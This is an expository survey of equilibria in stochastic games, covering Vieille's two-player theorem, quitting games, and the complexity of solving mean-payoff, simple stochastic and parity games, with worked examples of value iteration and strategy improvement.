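Vrieze and Thuijsman proved in 1989 that every two-player absorbing game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. In 2000 Nicolas Vieille extended this to all finite two-player games. For every ε, there is a pair of strategies whose average payoffs settle near a fixed target, and neither player can gain more than ε by deviating in any sufficiently long game. The same pair is a 2ε-equilibrium when players discount future payoffs but are sufficiently patient. In Sorin's game, very patient players therefore have approximate equilibria with payoffs near (1/2, 1),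 although their only exact equilibrium payoff is (1/2, 2/3).

The first half of the proof, by Vieille, in *Two-Player Stochastic Games I*, simplifies the game without adding any equilibrium payoffs. After rescaling, all of player 1's rewards are negative and all of player 2's are positive. Vieille then makes three changes:

- Some groups of states allow the players to stay inside for ever and to earn an average that neither would give up in exchange for being punished. Each state in such a group becomes an absorbing state that pays this average.
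- From other groups the players can leave together according to a fixed lottery over the next states, and neither gains by sabotaging the exit. In each such group the players lose their choices, and the lottery decides where play goes.
- All rewards before play reaches an absorbing state become 0.

The result is a recursive game in which player 2 gets a positive payoff in every absorbing state and has a stationary strategy that is sure to end play. Every equilibrium payoff of this game is also an equilibrium payoff of the original one. In a companion paper, Vieille proved that such recursive games always have an equilibrium payoff. *A Proof of the Vieille Result Using a Kind of Discount Factor* (Simon, 2011) replaces this second half of the proof with an argument that uses a different discount rate in each state.

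Small errors matter in such constructions because a player who gains a little at every stage might gain a lot in the end. Simon shows that if the players' behaviour depends only on a finite set of n states and no two payoffs differ by more than M, then the strategies form an ε-equilibrium whenever no deviation at a single stage gains more than ε³/(nM).

### Tests, threats and the memory they need

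When the players are meant to stay in a group of states, the plan cycles them through the group's subgroups, keeping them in each for a planned number of stages so that the overall average payoff comes close to the target. Each player monitors the other and immediately punishes any action the plan rules out. After a long initial period, an average payoff more than ε from the target also triggers punishment.

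An honest player must rarely fail the tests, and a cheat must have nothing to gain. By the law of large numbers, a long enough initial period keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole infinite play to at most ε/2. Cheating gains nothing because a player who passes both tests forever earns about the target, while a player who fails one earns no more than the punishment level from then on, and the group was chosen so that the target is at least as good. The punishment is a near-optimal strategy, of the kind Mertens and Neyman constructed, for the zero-sum game in which one player tries only to keep the other's payoff down.

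Leaving a group on schedule needs a deadline as well. A two-by-two game from Thuijsman illustrates the problem:

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays T | (0, 0), and play goes on | (−2, 1) forever |
| Player 1 plays B | (−1, 2) forever | (−1, 1) forever |

The players could agree that player 2 plays L and player 1 ends the game with B, for a payoff of (−1, 2). But player 1 would rather play T forever and get 0. So player 2 sets a deadline and switches to R for good if player 1 has not ended the game by then. Player 1 would then get at most −1, and so no longer has a reason to wait.

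Players need memory to keep the running totals and stage count used in the tests, both of which grow with the length of play, and the Mertens–Neyman score used in the punishment phase. Still, as long as nobody fails a test, the players' behaviour stays close to a single pair of stationary strategies. Solan, in *Uniform Equilibrium*, calls an equilibrium with this structure "perturbed" and notes that such equilibria exist in every class of game for which researchers had proved existence up to then.

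*Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs* (2022) extends the theorem to other long-run payoffs that do not change when the stream of rewards shifts by a stage.

### Games with stationary ε-equilibria

If play returns to every state infinitely often under all stationary strategies, the mean payoff is continuous again, and Solan reports that such games have stationary equilibria for any number of players. *A finite step algorithm via a bimatrix game to a single controller* (1993) gives a finite algorithm for two-player games in which one player controls all the transitions. The algorithm builds a one-stage game in which each player's actions are their pure stationary strategies in the stochastic game. Any equilibrium of the one-stage game yields an equilibrium of the stochastic game, but the one-stage game can be exponentially larger. The method also works for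 all discounted games with a single controller.

Absorbing games do not always have stationary ε-equilibria. The Big Match is a counterexample, because each strategy in an ε-equilibrium of a zero-sum game must be near-optimal, and player 1 has no near-optimal stationary strategy in this one. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze proved in *Recursive Repeated Games with Absorbing States* that two-player absorbing games always have stationary ε-equilibria if every reward is 0 until play ends.

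Thuijsman's two-by-two game belongs to this class, and in it player 2 can make the threat with a stationary strategy. Suppose player 1 always plays B and player 2 plays R with a small probability δ at every stage. If player 1 instead keeps playing T, player 2 eventually plays R and player 1 ends up with −2. So B is player 1's best reply, and the threat lowers player 2's payoff by only δ.

The theorem does not extend to games with a second non-absorbing state, even if the players move in turn.

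### A plan and a threat in turn-based games

Thuijsman gives a turn-based game with two players and four states:

- In state 1, player 1 chooses between "take", which ends the game with payoff (2, 1), and "gamble". A gamble ends the game with payoff (3, −1) with probability 1/2 and otherwise leads to state 2.
- In state 2, player 2 chooses between "return", which leads back to state 1, and "stay", which keeps play in state 2 with reward (0, 0).

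No pair of stationary strategies is an ε-equilibrium from both states when ε is small. If player 2 returns with positive probability, player 1 can keep gambling until the payoff of 3 arrives, and so takes rarely, if at all. Player 2 then expects about −1 and does better by staying. But if player 2 always stays, a gamble is worth only 3/2 to player 1, who therefore takes. Player 2 then does better by returning from state 2, which brings 1 instead of 0.

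One bit of memory is enough for an equilibrium. Player 2 returns and player 1 takes, which gives payoffs (2, 1) from either state. Player 2 remembers whether player 1 has ever gambled and, if so, stays in state 2 forever. Gambling then gives player 1 only 3/2, less than the 2 from taking. Player 2 gets 1 and cannot do better.

A similar method works in every turn-based game, with or without chance and with any number of players. Thuijsman and Raghavan proved in 1997 that these games always have an exact equilibrium. For each player i, let v_i(s) be the value in state s of the zero-sum game in which all the other players team up against i. This is a two-player turn-based game, so both sides have optimal pure stationary strategies.

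1. Each player i starts with the strategy that is optimal for i in that game. Together these strategies form the plan.
2. If player i is the first to depart from the plan, the others switch to their joint optimal strategy against i and keep to it for ever.

Player i's strategy guarantees v_i, so following the plan from state s gives player i at least v_i(s). If player i departs in s, they get at most the average of v_i over the possible next states. This average cannot exceed v_i(s), since otherwise player i could secure more than v_i(s) from s, so player i gains nothing by departing. Because the plan is pure, everyone sees a departure at once, without statistical tests. With n players, each one has to remember only which of the others, if any, departed first, which takes n memory states, or one bit for two players.

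The recipe does not always produce the best equilibrium. In Thuijsman's four-state game, following it means player 2 stays in state 2, so from there both players get 0, instead of 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2.

### A three-player game with no stationary ε-equilibrium

In a quitting game, each player either continues or quits at every stage. The game ends as soon as anyone quits, and the payoff depends on who did. If nobody ever quits, everyone gets 0. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze studied a quitting game with three players in 1997:

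| Who quits | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only player 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Only player 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Only player 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three players are ordered in a cycle, with player 1 following player 3. If one player quits alone, that player gets 1, the next player gets 3, and the remaining player gets 0.

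Threats are useless here because the game ends as soon as any player stops, which leaves no chance to punish a deviator. While the game lasts, the players have nothing to remember except the stage number, which their strategies can use.

The game has no exact stationary equilibrium. If nobody quits, any player gains by quitting. If only player 1 ever quits, player 3 gets 0 but could get 1 by quitting. If only players 1 and 2 ever quit, player 2 would get 3 by leaving it to player 1 but at most 1 by quitting. The game is the same when the players' roles rotate, so the other cases with one or two quitters fail as well.

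That leaves the case in which all three quit with positive probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ per stage. For player 2, quitting is worth 1 − p₁, because it pays 0 if player 1 quits at the same stage and 1 otherwise. Waiting until another player ends the game is worth

p₁(3 − 2p₃)/(p₁ + p₃ − p₁p₃).

This falls as p₃ rises. At p₃ = p₁ it equals (3 − 2p₁)/(2 − p₁), which is at least 1 and so more than player 2 gets by quitting. Player 2 is therefore willing to quit only if p₃ > p₁. By symmetry, player 3 is willing only if p₁ > p₂, and player 1 only if p₂ > p₃. These three conditions cannot all hold. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze proved that, for small ε, stationary ε-equilibria do not exist either.

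An equilibrium does exist if the players take turns. At stage 1 player 1 quits with probability 1/2 while the others continue, at stage 2 player 2 does the same, at stage 3 player 3, and then the cycle starts again. The expected payoff g satisfies

g = ½(1, 3, 0) + ¼(0, 1, 3) + ⅛(3, 0, 1) + ⅛g,

so g = (1, 2, 1). If play survives the first stage, the expected payoff becomes (1, 1, 2), because the roles have moved on by one player.

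Solan checks the first stage for each player. Players 1 and 3 each get 1 whether they continue or quit. Player 2 gets ½·3 + ½·1 = 2 by continuing and only 1/2 by quitting. The other stages are the same with the roles rotated. Each player needs to track only the current position in the three-stage cycle, which a stationary strategy cannot do.

### More than two players

Solan proved in 1999 that every three-player absorbing game has an ε-equilibrium. In games where a lone quitter ends play, as above, the proof takes the limit of stationary equilibria of a modified discounted game as λ goes to 0. If play ends with probability 1 under the limit, the game has a nearly stationary equilibrium. Otherwise the players either stay where they are, deterred from leaving by threats, or use a cycle like the one above. This approach fails with four players, as Solan and Vieille showed by constructing a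 four-player game in which no equilibrium has the perturbed form.

They also showed that quitting games with any number of players have cyclic ε-equilibria if a player who quits alone gets 1 and one who quits together with others gets at most 1. The cycle may become longer as ε shrinks, and Solan asks whether its length is bounded. *Absorption Paths and Equilibria in Quitting Games* treats another class by replacing strategies with a new object, a path that describes how play ends. The mean payoff is continuous on these paths.

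In 2022 it was still unknown whether every game with three or more players has an ε-equilibrium, and *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs* listed only special cases where one was known to exist. Solan and Vieille proved a weaker result that covers all finite games. An approximate equilibrium always exists if an outside device sends each player a private signal at every stage, based on past signals but not on past play. Players punish one another only for disobeying the device's recommendations.

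### The cost of finding an equilibrium

For turn-based games, the plan-and-threat method reduces finding an equilibrium to solving one zero-sum game per player. In games without chance, the November 2026 algorithm of Lu and colleagues solves these zero-sum games in polynomial time, so computers can also find an equilibrium in polynomial time.

The natural complexity class for finding a stationary equilibrium is PPAD. If each point in a directed graph has at most one arrow leading in and one leading out, the graph consists of separate paths and loops, so a path with one end must have another. PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce in polynomial time to finding a second end when given the first, where the graph may have exponentially many points and the input is only a short program that computes a point's neighbours. A solution always exists, so PPAD lies inside TFNP, but nobody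 knows a polynomial-time method that works for all these graphs. Chen and Deng proved in 2006 that finding an equilibrium of a two-player, one-stage game is already as hard as any problem in PPAD.

Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford proved in 2022 that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium of a discounted game, with any number of players, is in PPAD. Adding states and an infinite future therefore does not move the problem to a higher complexity class than the one-stage case. They also showed that the problem remains PPAD-hard when players take turns. The turn-based problem is hard because the strategies must be memoryless. With memory, the plan-and-threat method works for these games too, and it requires solving only one zero-sum game per player.

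Many applications need an equilibrium whose payoffs lie within given bounds. *The Weak Negotiation Function* (Brice, 2026) states a well-known rule that describes all equilibrium outcomes for pure strategies in turn-based games without chance. A play is the outcome of an equilibrium exactly if each player gets at least the punishment level of every state they control that the play visits. A player who got less than the punishment level of such a state would deviate there and accept the punishment.

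Ummels and Wojtczak showed in 2011 that an algorithm can decide whether a mean-payoff game without chance has a pure equilibrium with payoffs within given bounds. If the players may randomise, the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every game. Their proof for turn-based games uses 14 players. They also proved that when players move simultaneously, no algorithm can decide even whether an exact equilibrium exists. In 2014 Bouyer, Markey and Stan proved that the question about bounds is undecidable for simultaneous-move games with only three players.

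### Credible threats

The threats in these equilibria may hurt the player who carries them out. In Thuijsman's four-state game, player 2 punishes a gamble by staying in state 2 for a payoff of 0, although returning would give player 2 a payoff of 1 if player 1 then chose to take. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium after every history, including those that cannot occur if the players follow their strategies.

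In Brice's two-player example, player 1 can stay in state a or move to b, and player 2 can stay in b or move to c. Both players get 1 if play reaches c and 0 otherwise. If player 2 plans to stay in b, player 1 gains nothing by leaving a. Both players staying is therefore an equilibrium, in which each gets 0, but it is not subgame-perfect, because in b player 2 would do better by moving to c.

Brice and colleagues capture this reasoning with the negotiation function. It takes a list of the lowest payoffs that the players will accept in each state and returns, for each state, the best payoff that the player in charge can secure if the others only use threats consistent with the list. If the players start with no demands, the first application gives the punishment levels, which are 0 in a and 1 in b and c. In the second, player 2 must go on to c if play reaches b, because player 2 demands 1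 there, so player 1 can secure 1 from a. Further applications do not change the list. The subgame-perfect outcomes are exactly the plays that satisfy a list that the function leaves unchanged.

In mean-payoff games, repeatedly applying the map may not produce a list that the map leaves unchanged in finitely many steps. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard nevertheless proved that deciding whether a game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with payoffs in given bounds is NP-complete. A "yes" answer has a short proof, which consists of such an unchanging list, written with polynomially many digits, and a play that respects it.

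Subgame-perfect equilibria do not always exist, even if the players may randomise. Weak subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no player gains by departing from the plan finitely many times, always exist in turn-based mean-payoff games without chance. For example, suppose a lone player can stay in a state with reward 1 or leave for a state with reward 0 for ever, and the plan is always to leave. Staying for a while and then leaving still gives a mean payoff of 0, so the plan is a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium, although staying for ever would give 1. Brice proved in 2026 that deciding whether an equilibrium exists with payoffs within given bounds is NP-complete for weak equilibria too, and gave a shorter proof that weak equilibria always exist.

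In 2016 Kuipers, Flesch, Schoenmakers and Vrieze conjectured that every such game has a randomised subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. The conjecture is still open. Brice notes that in the known examples the players need only take some action with a tiny probability. This punishes anyone who deviates for ever, much as player 2's rare R does in Thuijsman's two-by-two game.

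## Turn-based games in NP and coNP, 1988 to 2026

The running time of the plan-and-threat method depends on how fast zero-sum turn-based games can be solved. In 1988 Gurvich, Karzanov and Khachiyan published an algorithm for games without chance whose running time can grow in proportion to the largest reward. Their paper also announced a polynomial-time algorithm, but Zwick and Paterson report in *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs* (1996) that Karzanov later said this claim was a mistake. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists remained an open question for 38 years.

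### Short proofs for both answers

The threshold question is whether the value of a given state is at least v. Both players have optimal pure stationary strategies, so a "yes" answer has a short proof, a list of one move for each of player 1's states. To check it, delete player 1's other moves. Only player 2 now has choices, and the best one is to go to the reachable cycle with the lowest average reward and repeat it forever. Karp's 1978 algorithm finds this average in time proportional to nm, where n is the number of states and m is the number of moves. The proof is valid if the average is at least v. A strategy for player 2 proves a "no" answer in the same way, so the threshold question is in NP ∩ coNP.

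The following game without chance has three states, and it will serve as an example for several algorithms:

- In A, player 1 either stays, with reward 0, or crosses to B, with reward 1.
- In B, player 2 either returns to A, with reward 0, or leaves for C, with reward −1.
- In C, nobody has a choice, and the reward is 1 forever.

The strategy "cross" proves that A is worth at least 1/2, because the only cycles left are the one between A and B, with average 1/2, and the loop at C, with average 1. The strategy "return" proves that A is worth at most 1/2, because player 1 can then only loop at A, with average 0, or alternate between A and B, with average 1/2.

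Zwick and Paterson also describe a proof that takes only linear time to check. It gives each state s a number h(s), called a potential. To show that every state is worth at least v, each of player 1's states needs at least one move from s to t with

h(s) + r(s, t) ≥ h(t) + v,

and in player 2's states every move must satisfy this inequality. If player 1 sticks to such moves, the rewards over k stages add up to at least kv plus the change in potential, which stays bounded. In the example, v = 1/2 works with h(A) = 0, h(B) = 1/2 and h(C) = −1.

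Jurdziński later showed that the proofs can be chosen so that each correct answer has exactly one proof. This places the problem in UP ∩ coUP, a class inside NP ∩ coNP. In 1996 Zwick and Paterson knew of only a few other problems in NP ∩ coNP with pseudo-polynomial algorithms but no known polynomial ones. One was testing whether a number is prime, which was shown to be in P in 2002.

The argument also works for games with chance. After one player fixes a strategy, the other faces a Markov decision process, which linear programming solves in polynomial time.

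### Value iteration

Zwick and Paterson's algorithm computes the values of finite games. Let v_k(s) be the total reward that player 1 can secure in exactly k stages from s. Then v₀(s) = 0, and

- v_k(s) = max over moves from s to t of [ r(s, t) + v_{k−1}(t) ] if player 1 moves in s,
- v_k(s) = min over moves from s to t of [ r(s, t) + v_{k−1}(t) ] if player 2 moves in s.

Each round looks at every move once, so k rounds take time proportional to km. If rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, the result satisfies

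k·v(s) − 2nW ≤ v_k(s) ≤ k·v(s) + 2nW.

The proof uses the cycle-deleting argument of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski. If player 1 follows an optimal pure stationary strategy, every deleted cycle has an average of at least v(s), and at most n moves remain, each worth at least −W. The total is therefore at least (k − n)·v(s) − nW, which is at least k·v(s) − 2nW because v(s) is at most W. Player 2's optimal strategy gives the upper bound.

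So v_k(s)/k differs from v(s) by at most 2nW/k. The possible values of v(s) are fractions with denominators at most n, so any two distinct ones differ by at least 1/(n(n − 1)). With k = 4n³W rounds, the error is at most 1/(2n²), which is less than half that gap, so the algorithm rounds v_k(s)/k to the only possible value within 1/(2n²) of it. The total time is O(n³mW).

In the three-state game, n = 3 and W = 1, so k = 108.

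| Stages k | v_k(A) | v_k(B) | v_k(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 108 | 54 | 53 | 108 |

Dividing the last row by 108 gives 0.5, about 0.491 and 1. The error is at most 1/18, or about 0.056, and 1/2 is the only fraction with denominator at most 3 that close to 0.491. So A and B are worth 1/2 and C is worth 1.

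The best moves in the finite games are not always best in the infinite game. With two stages left in A, player 1 does best to stay and then cross at the last stage, because crossing at once would let player 2 leave B at the last stage for a reward of −1. Zwick and Paterson therefore find optimal strategies differently. They remove half of the moves from one state and compute its value again. If the value has not changed, some optimal strategy uses none of the removed moves; otherwise, some optimal strategy uses one of them. Each test therefore rules out half of the moves at that state, and repeating it until every state has one move left takes O(n⁴mW log(m/n)) time in total.

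The number of rounds grows with W itself. If every reward in the example were a million times larger, the algorithm would need 108 million rounds, although the rewards would have only six more digits. Zwick and Paterson also give a game with two cycles, of lengths n − 1 and n, for which the method needs on the order of n³W rounds. Brim and colleagues later improved the bound to O(nmW log W). According to *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* (Ohlmann, 2026), this was still the best pseudo-polynomial bound in March 2026.

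### From mean payoff to a race for a target

Games without chance reduce to discounted games with a single, explicit discount rate. Once both players fix pure stationary strategies, play follows a path of fewer than n moves and then repeats a cycle. With discount rate λ, the first n stages together weigh at most nλ, so the path has little effect on the discounted value when λ is small. Zwick and Paterson show that the discounted value differs from the mean-payoff value by at most 2nλW. At λ = 1/(4n³W), the difference is at most 1/(2n²), and rounding recovers the exact value as before. In the three-state game, λ = 1/108 gives discounted values of 108/215 ≈ 0.502 for A and 107/215 ≈ 0.498 for B.

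The next step turns the discounted game into a simple stochastic game, a type of game whose complexity Anne Condon studied in 1992. A token moves on a graph whose states belong to player 1, to player 2 or to chance. In Condon's basic version, every chance state has two exits with probability 1/2 each. Player 1 wins if the token reaches a "win" state, and player 2 wins if it reaches a "lose" state or moves forever. The value of a state is the probability that player 1 wins from there under optimal play. Condon proved that deciding whether this value is at least a given number is in NP ∩ coNP.

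The conversion of a discounted game first rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. After a move with rescaled reward r, the game stops with probability λ. If it stops, player 1 wins with probability r. If it continues, the token goes where the move leads. Play stops at stage t with probability λ(1 − λ)^(t−1), which is the weight of stage t in the discounted payoff, so player 1's probability of winning equals the rescaled discounted payoff. From A in the example, player 1 wins with probability (1 + 108/215)/2, or about 0.751.

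Fair coins can produce the unequal probabilities. For a probability of 1/108, seven coin tosses have 128 possible outcomes. One outcome means "stop", 107 mean "go on", and the other 20 mean "toss all seven again". By grouping outcomes into blocks, Zwick and Paterson need only about as many chance states as the probability has binary digits. The conversion therefore takes polynomial time, even if W has hundreds of digits.

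### One problem with many names

The conversion shows that simple stochastic games are at least as hard as mean-payoff games without chance. Zwick and Paterson believed that simple stochastic games were strictly harder. If the mean-payoff games also allow chance, each problem reduces to the other. Andersson and Miltersen (2009), in *The Complexity of Solving Stochastic Games on Graphs*, list seven equivalent problems, including simple stochastic games, discounted turn-based games and turn-based mean-payoff games with chance. A fast method for any one of them, called polynomially many times, solves any other.

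Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, give short proofs of the main steps. The first step replaces a mean-payoff game by a discounted game with a small enough λ. Such a rate exists by the argument of Liggett and Lippman, in which the ranking of pure stationary strategies stops changing as λ falls. To find an explicit rate, Gurvich and Miltersen write the difference between two discounted payoffs as a ratio of polynomials in λ with integer coefficients. The sign of such a polynomial cannot change once λ is below roughly the inverse of its largest coefficient. If the numerators and denominators in the game are at most M in absolute value, this gives the rate

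λ = 1 / ( (n!)² · 2^(2n+3) · M^(2n²) ).

With n = 10 and M = 10, this is about 10⁻²²⁰. Value iteration at that rate would take far too long to run, but the rate can be written in about 220 digits, so it can be included in the description of the discounted game. The second step converts the discounted game to a simple stochastic game. The third turns a simple stochastic game back into a mean-payoff game by paying 1 per stage in the "win" state and 0 everywhere else.

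The game produced by the third step contains no numbers except 0, 1 and 1/2. A pseudo-polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games with chance would be fast on such games, so it would solve all simple stochastic games, and hence all mean-payoff games, in polynomial time. For mean-payoff games without chance, a pseudo-polynomial algorithm was already known, but no polynomial one was known until 2026.

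The number of chance states matters more than whether a game has any. Boros, Elbassioni, Gurvich and Makino found a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for games with a fixed number of chance states. *Universal Complexity Bounds Based on Value Iteration and Application to Entropy Games* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2022) improved its bounds with a new analysis of value iteration. In November 2026, Lu and colleagues gave a polynomial algorithm for the same case.

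In *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Programming*, Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra reduce simple stochastic games to semidefinite programming, a standard problem in continuous optimisation. Semidefinite programs generalise linear programs by requiring a matrix of unknowns to have no negative eigenvalues. A polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether such programs have a solution would therefore solve all the games above, but none is known.

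### Improving a strategy step by step

Strategy improvement, also called policy iteration, works on strategies directly, whereas value iteration computes values first and strategies afterwards. It starts from any pure stationary strategy for player 1, computes player 2's best reply and the resulting payoffs, and looks for a state where another move would be better, judged by those payoffs. It switches to that move and repeats until no switch helps.

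In a discounted game, a strategy that no switch improves is optimal, because its payoffs solve Shapley's equation, which has only one solution. Each switch the method makes raises the payoff of some state and lowers none, so it never returns to an earlier strategy and must stop.

For the mean payoff, the method must compare biases as well as values. Biases are the corrections for early gains and losses that Blackwell optimality takes into account. Suppose player 1 starts with "stay" in the three-state game. Player 2 replies with "return", so A and B are both worth 0, and comparing values alone gives no reason to cross. But crossing collects a reward of 1 on the way to a state of equal value, so the method switches to "cross". The value of A rises to 1/2, and no further switch helps.

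A player with two moves in each of n states has 2ⁿ pure stationary strategies, and strategy improvement might visit very many of them. The most common version, Howard's, switches every state to its best available move at the same time and is fast in practice. The main result of *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* (2010) is that, if the discount rate is a fixed constant, the number of steps is polynomial in the numbers of states and moves, regardless of how many bits the rewards take to write down.

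For the mean payoff, Oliver Friedmann constructed parity games, a type of game defined below, on which the method takes exponentially many steps. John Fearnley then did the same for one-player games with chance. Both constructions make the method behave like a binary counter that runs through all its settings before stopping. Researchers later used such games to build linear programs on which the simplex method, the classical algorithm for solving them, takes exponentially many steps under several well-known rules for choosing each step.

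### Random choices and subexponential time

Choosing the switches at random avoids this trap. In 1995 Walter Ludwig gave a randomised version for simple stochastic games with n states and two moves per state that takes an expected e^(O(√n)) steps. A state with more moves can be split into several states with two moves each, but this may raise the number of states to about n², which makes the bound exponential in n again.

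In *A combinatorial strongly subexponential strategy improvement algorithm for mean payoff games*, Björklund and Vorobyov (2007) removed this restriction for games without chance, with a bound of 2^(O(√(n log n))). They turn the question of which states are worth more than 0 into a shortest-path problem. They add a move with reward 0 from every state of player 1 to a new exit. Player 1 fixes a strategy, and player 2 tries to reach the exit with the smallest possible total reward. Player 1 then switches to moves that increase these totals.

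In the three-state game, player 1 first takes the exit from A, so the totals from A and B are 0. Crossing to B would give 1 + 0 = 1, so player 1 switches. Now the cycle between A and B adds 1 each time round, and player 2 can no longer reach the exit. The totals become infinite, which shows that A and B have values greater than 0. The method only adds and compares whole numbers of about the same size as the rewards, whereas reducing the game to a simple stochastic game produces long fractions.

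Halman's *Strongly subexponential algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games* gave another explanation for these bounds. It showed that simple stochastic games are LP-type problems, a family of optimisation problems that share the combinatorial structure of linear programs. A fast randomised algorithm for the whole family already existed.

The simplest version of the randomised method is Random-Action-Removal, which Zwick (2026), in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm*, describes as follows:

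1. Pick at random a move of player 1 that the current strategy does not use, and remove it from the game.
2. Solve the smaller game by the same method, starting from the current strategy.
3. Put the move back. If switching to it does not improve the strategy, stop, because the strategy is optimal.
4. Otherwise switch to it, and run the method on the whole game from the improved strategy.

Much of the work is already done when the fourth step begins. Suppose player 1 has two moves in each of n states, so the current strategy leaves n moves unused. For each unused move, consider the best strategy that avoids it, and rank the moves by these strategies, from worst to best. Suppose the method removes the move of rank i and later switches to it. The new strategy is better than every strategy that avoids any of the first i moves. All further improvements must therefore use these i moves, so player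 1's choice is settled in i of the n states, although the algorithm cannot identify which ones.

Each rank is equally likely, so the expected number of steps is at most F(n), where F(0) = 1 and

F(n) = F(n − 1) + [ F(0) + F(1) + … + F(n − 1) ] / n.

The first values of F(n) are 1, 2, 3.5 and about 5.67, and F(n) is always below e^(2√n). For n = 100 this bound is about 5 × 10⁸ steps, while there are more than 10³⁰ strategies.

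Zwick's new result is a bound of e^(O(√(n ln(m/n)))) for games with more than two moves per state, where m is player 1's total number of moves. Earlier analyses had m/√n in place of m/n, which gives a larger exponent when each state has only a few moves.

All these bounds are for randomized algorithms. For deterministic algorithms, Ohlmann gives O(m·2^(n/2)·log W) as the best bound that did not grow in proportion to W. No deterministic subexponential algorithm was known in March 2026, but the *OpenAI Math Collection* (October 2026) contains a deterministic quasipolynomial algorithm.

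### Parity games

A parity game is a turn-based game without chance in which every state has a whole number called its priority. Player 1 wins if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even, and player 2 wins if it is odd. Parity games can express whether a program can keep to its specification forever, whatever its environment does.

Parity games are a special case of mean-payoff games in which each move out of a state with priority p has reward (−n)^p, where n is the number of states. If the highest priority p on a cycle is even, it contributes at least n^p to the total. The at most n − 1 other moves with lower priorities can subtract at most (n − 1)·n^(p−1), so the total is positive. If the highest priority is odd, the total is negative by the same argument. Player 1 therefore wins the parity game exactly when the mean-payoff value is positive.

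With 1,000 states and priorities up to 10, the rewards this produces reach 10³⁰, and value iteration would need more than 10³⁰ rounds.

In 2017 Calude, Jain, Khoussainov, Li and Stephan solved parity games in quasipolynomial time. Their algorithm attaches a short record of the play so far to each state. The record has slots numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, each either blank or holding one priority. If slot i is filled, play has passed through 2^i marked stages, and the highest priority between each marked stage and the next is even.

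The slots fill like the digits of a binary counter. Suppose priority 2 occurs repeatedly. The first occurrence fills slot 0. The second clears slot 0 and fills slot 1. The third fills slot 0 again, and the fourth clears slots 0 and 1 and fills slot 2. If priority 5 then occurs, it overwrites the 2 in slot 2, because the chain of marked stages can no longer be extended with small even priorities. A later 6 would replace the 5 and make the chain usable again.

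Once a slot i with 2^i > n is filled, two of the marked stages must have been in the same state. The loop between them has an even highest priority, so the algorithm declares player 1 the winner. If player 2 can win, player 2 has a pure stationary winning strategy, which allows no such loop. If player 1 can win, a pure stationary winning strategy eventually fills the slot. This turns the parity game into one where player 1 tries to reach a target, and such games are easy to solve when they involve no chance.

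A game with n states and d different priorities has at most (d + 1)^(log₂ n + 2) records, which is quasipolynomial in the size of the game. For 1,000 states and 10 priorities, 11 slots are enough, and there are about 3 × 10¹¹ records.

The method works because a high priority cancels everything below it, so a single number can summarise a long stretch of play. Under the mean payoff, small rewards add up. A million rewards of −1 outweigh one reward of 999,999, so a record would have to track sums, which can take a vast number of values. Fijalkow, Gawrychowski and Ohlmann made this obstacle precise in 2020. They proved that the mean-payoff counterparts of the combinatorial structures behind all the quasipolynomial parity algorithms of the time grow like W^(1−1/n), which is hardly better than W. Measured by the number of distinct rewards instead of their size, the growth is exponential. Their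 theorem covers only this family of methods, and the quasipolynomial algorithm of 2026 uses fixed points instead.

Adding chance to a parity game gives a stochastic parity game, one of the seven problems that Andersson and Miltersen showed to be equivalent. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) gives a reduction that does not go through mean-payoff games.

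### Slightly random rewards

Strategy improvement, like the simplex method for linear programming, takes exponential time on some examples but performs well in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the simplex method's speed with smoothed analysis, which measures an algorithm's running time when an adversary chooses the worst possible input and a little random noise is then added to it. For games, the adversary chooses the graph and rewards between −1 and 1, and each reward then receives independent noise. The running time is allowed to grow polynomially with n, m and φ, where φ bounds the density of the noise. Less noise means a larger φ, and for normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, φ is 1/(σ√(2π)).

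In 2011 Boros and colleagues announced such a result for mean-payoff games without chance. Their proof works for one player, but they later retracted the claim for two players. Loff and Skomra (2024), in *Smoothed Analysis of Deterministic Discounted and Mean-Payoff Games*, proved it for ergodic graphs, on which all states have the same value whatever the rewards. Their version of strategy improvement changes the discount rate as it runs and finishes in polynomial time with high probability.

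*Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, October 2026) extended the result to all graphs without chance. Its algorithm runs strategy improvement at the discount rates e⁻¹, e⁻², e⁻³ and so on, restarting at each new rate. Strategy improvement is fast when the rate is not too small. Noise makes near-ties between moves unlikely, so a moderate rate usually gives strategies that are optimal for the mean payoff.

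Asadi and colleagues also bound the expected running time, which is a stronger guarantee than a high-probability bound. Suppose the running time is at most 1/δ² steps with probability 1 − δ, for every δ. It could still exceed t steps with probability 1/√t, so if it can reach 2ⁿ steps, its average could be about 2^(n/2). An ordinary randomised algorithm can be restarted with new random choices after a bad run, but here the noise is part of the input, so a restart does not change it.

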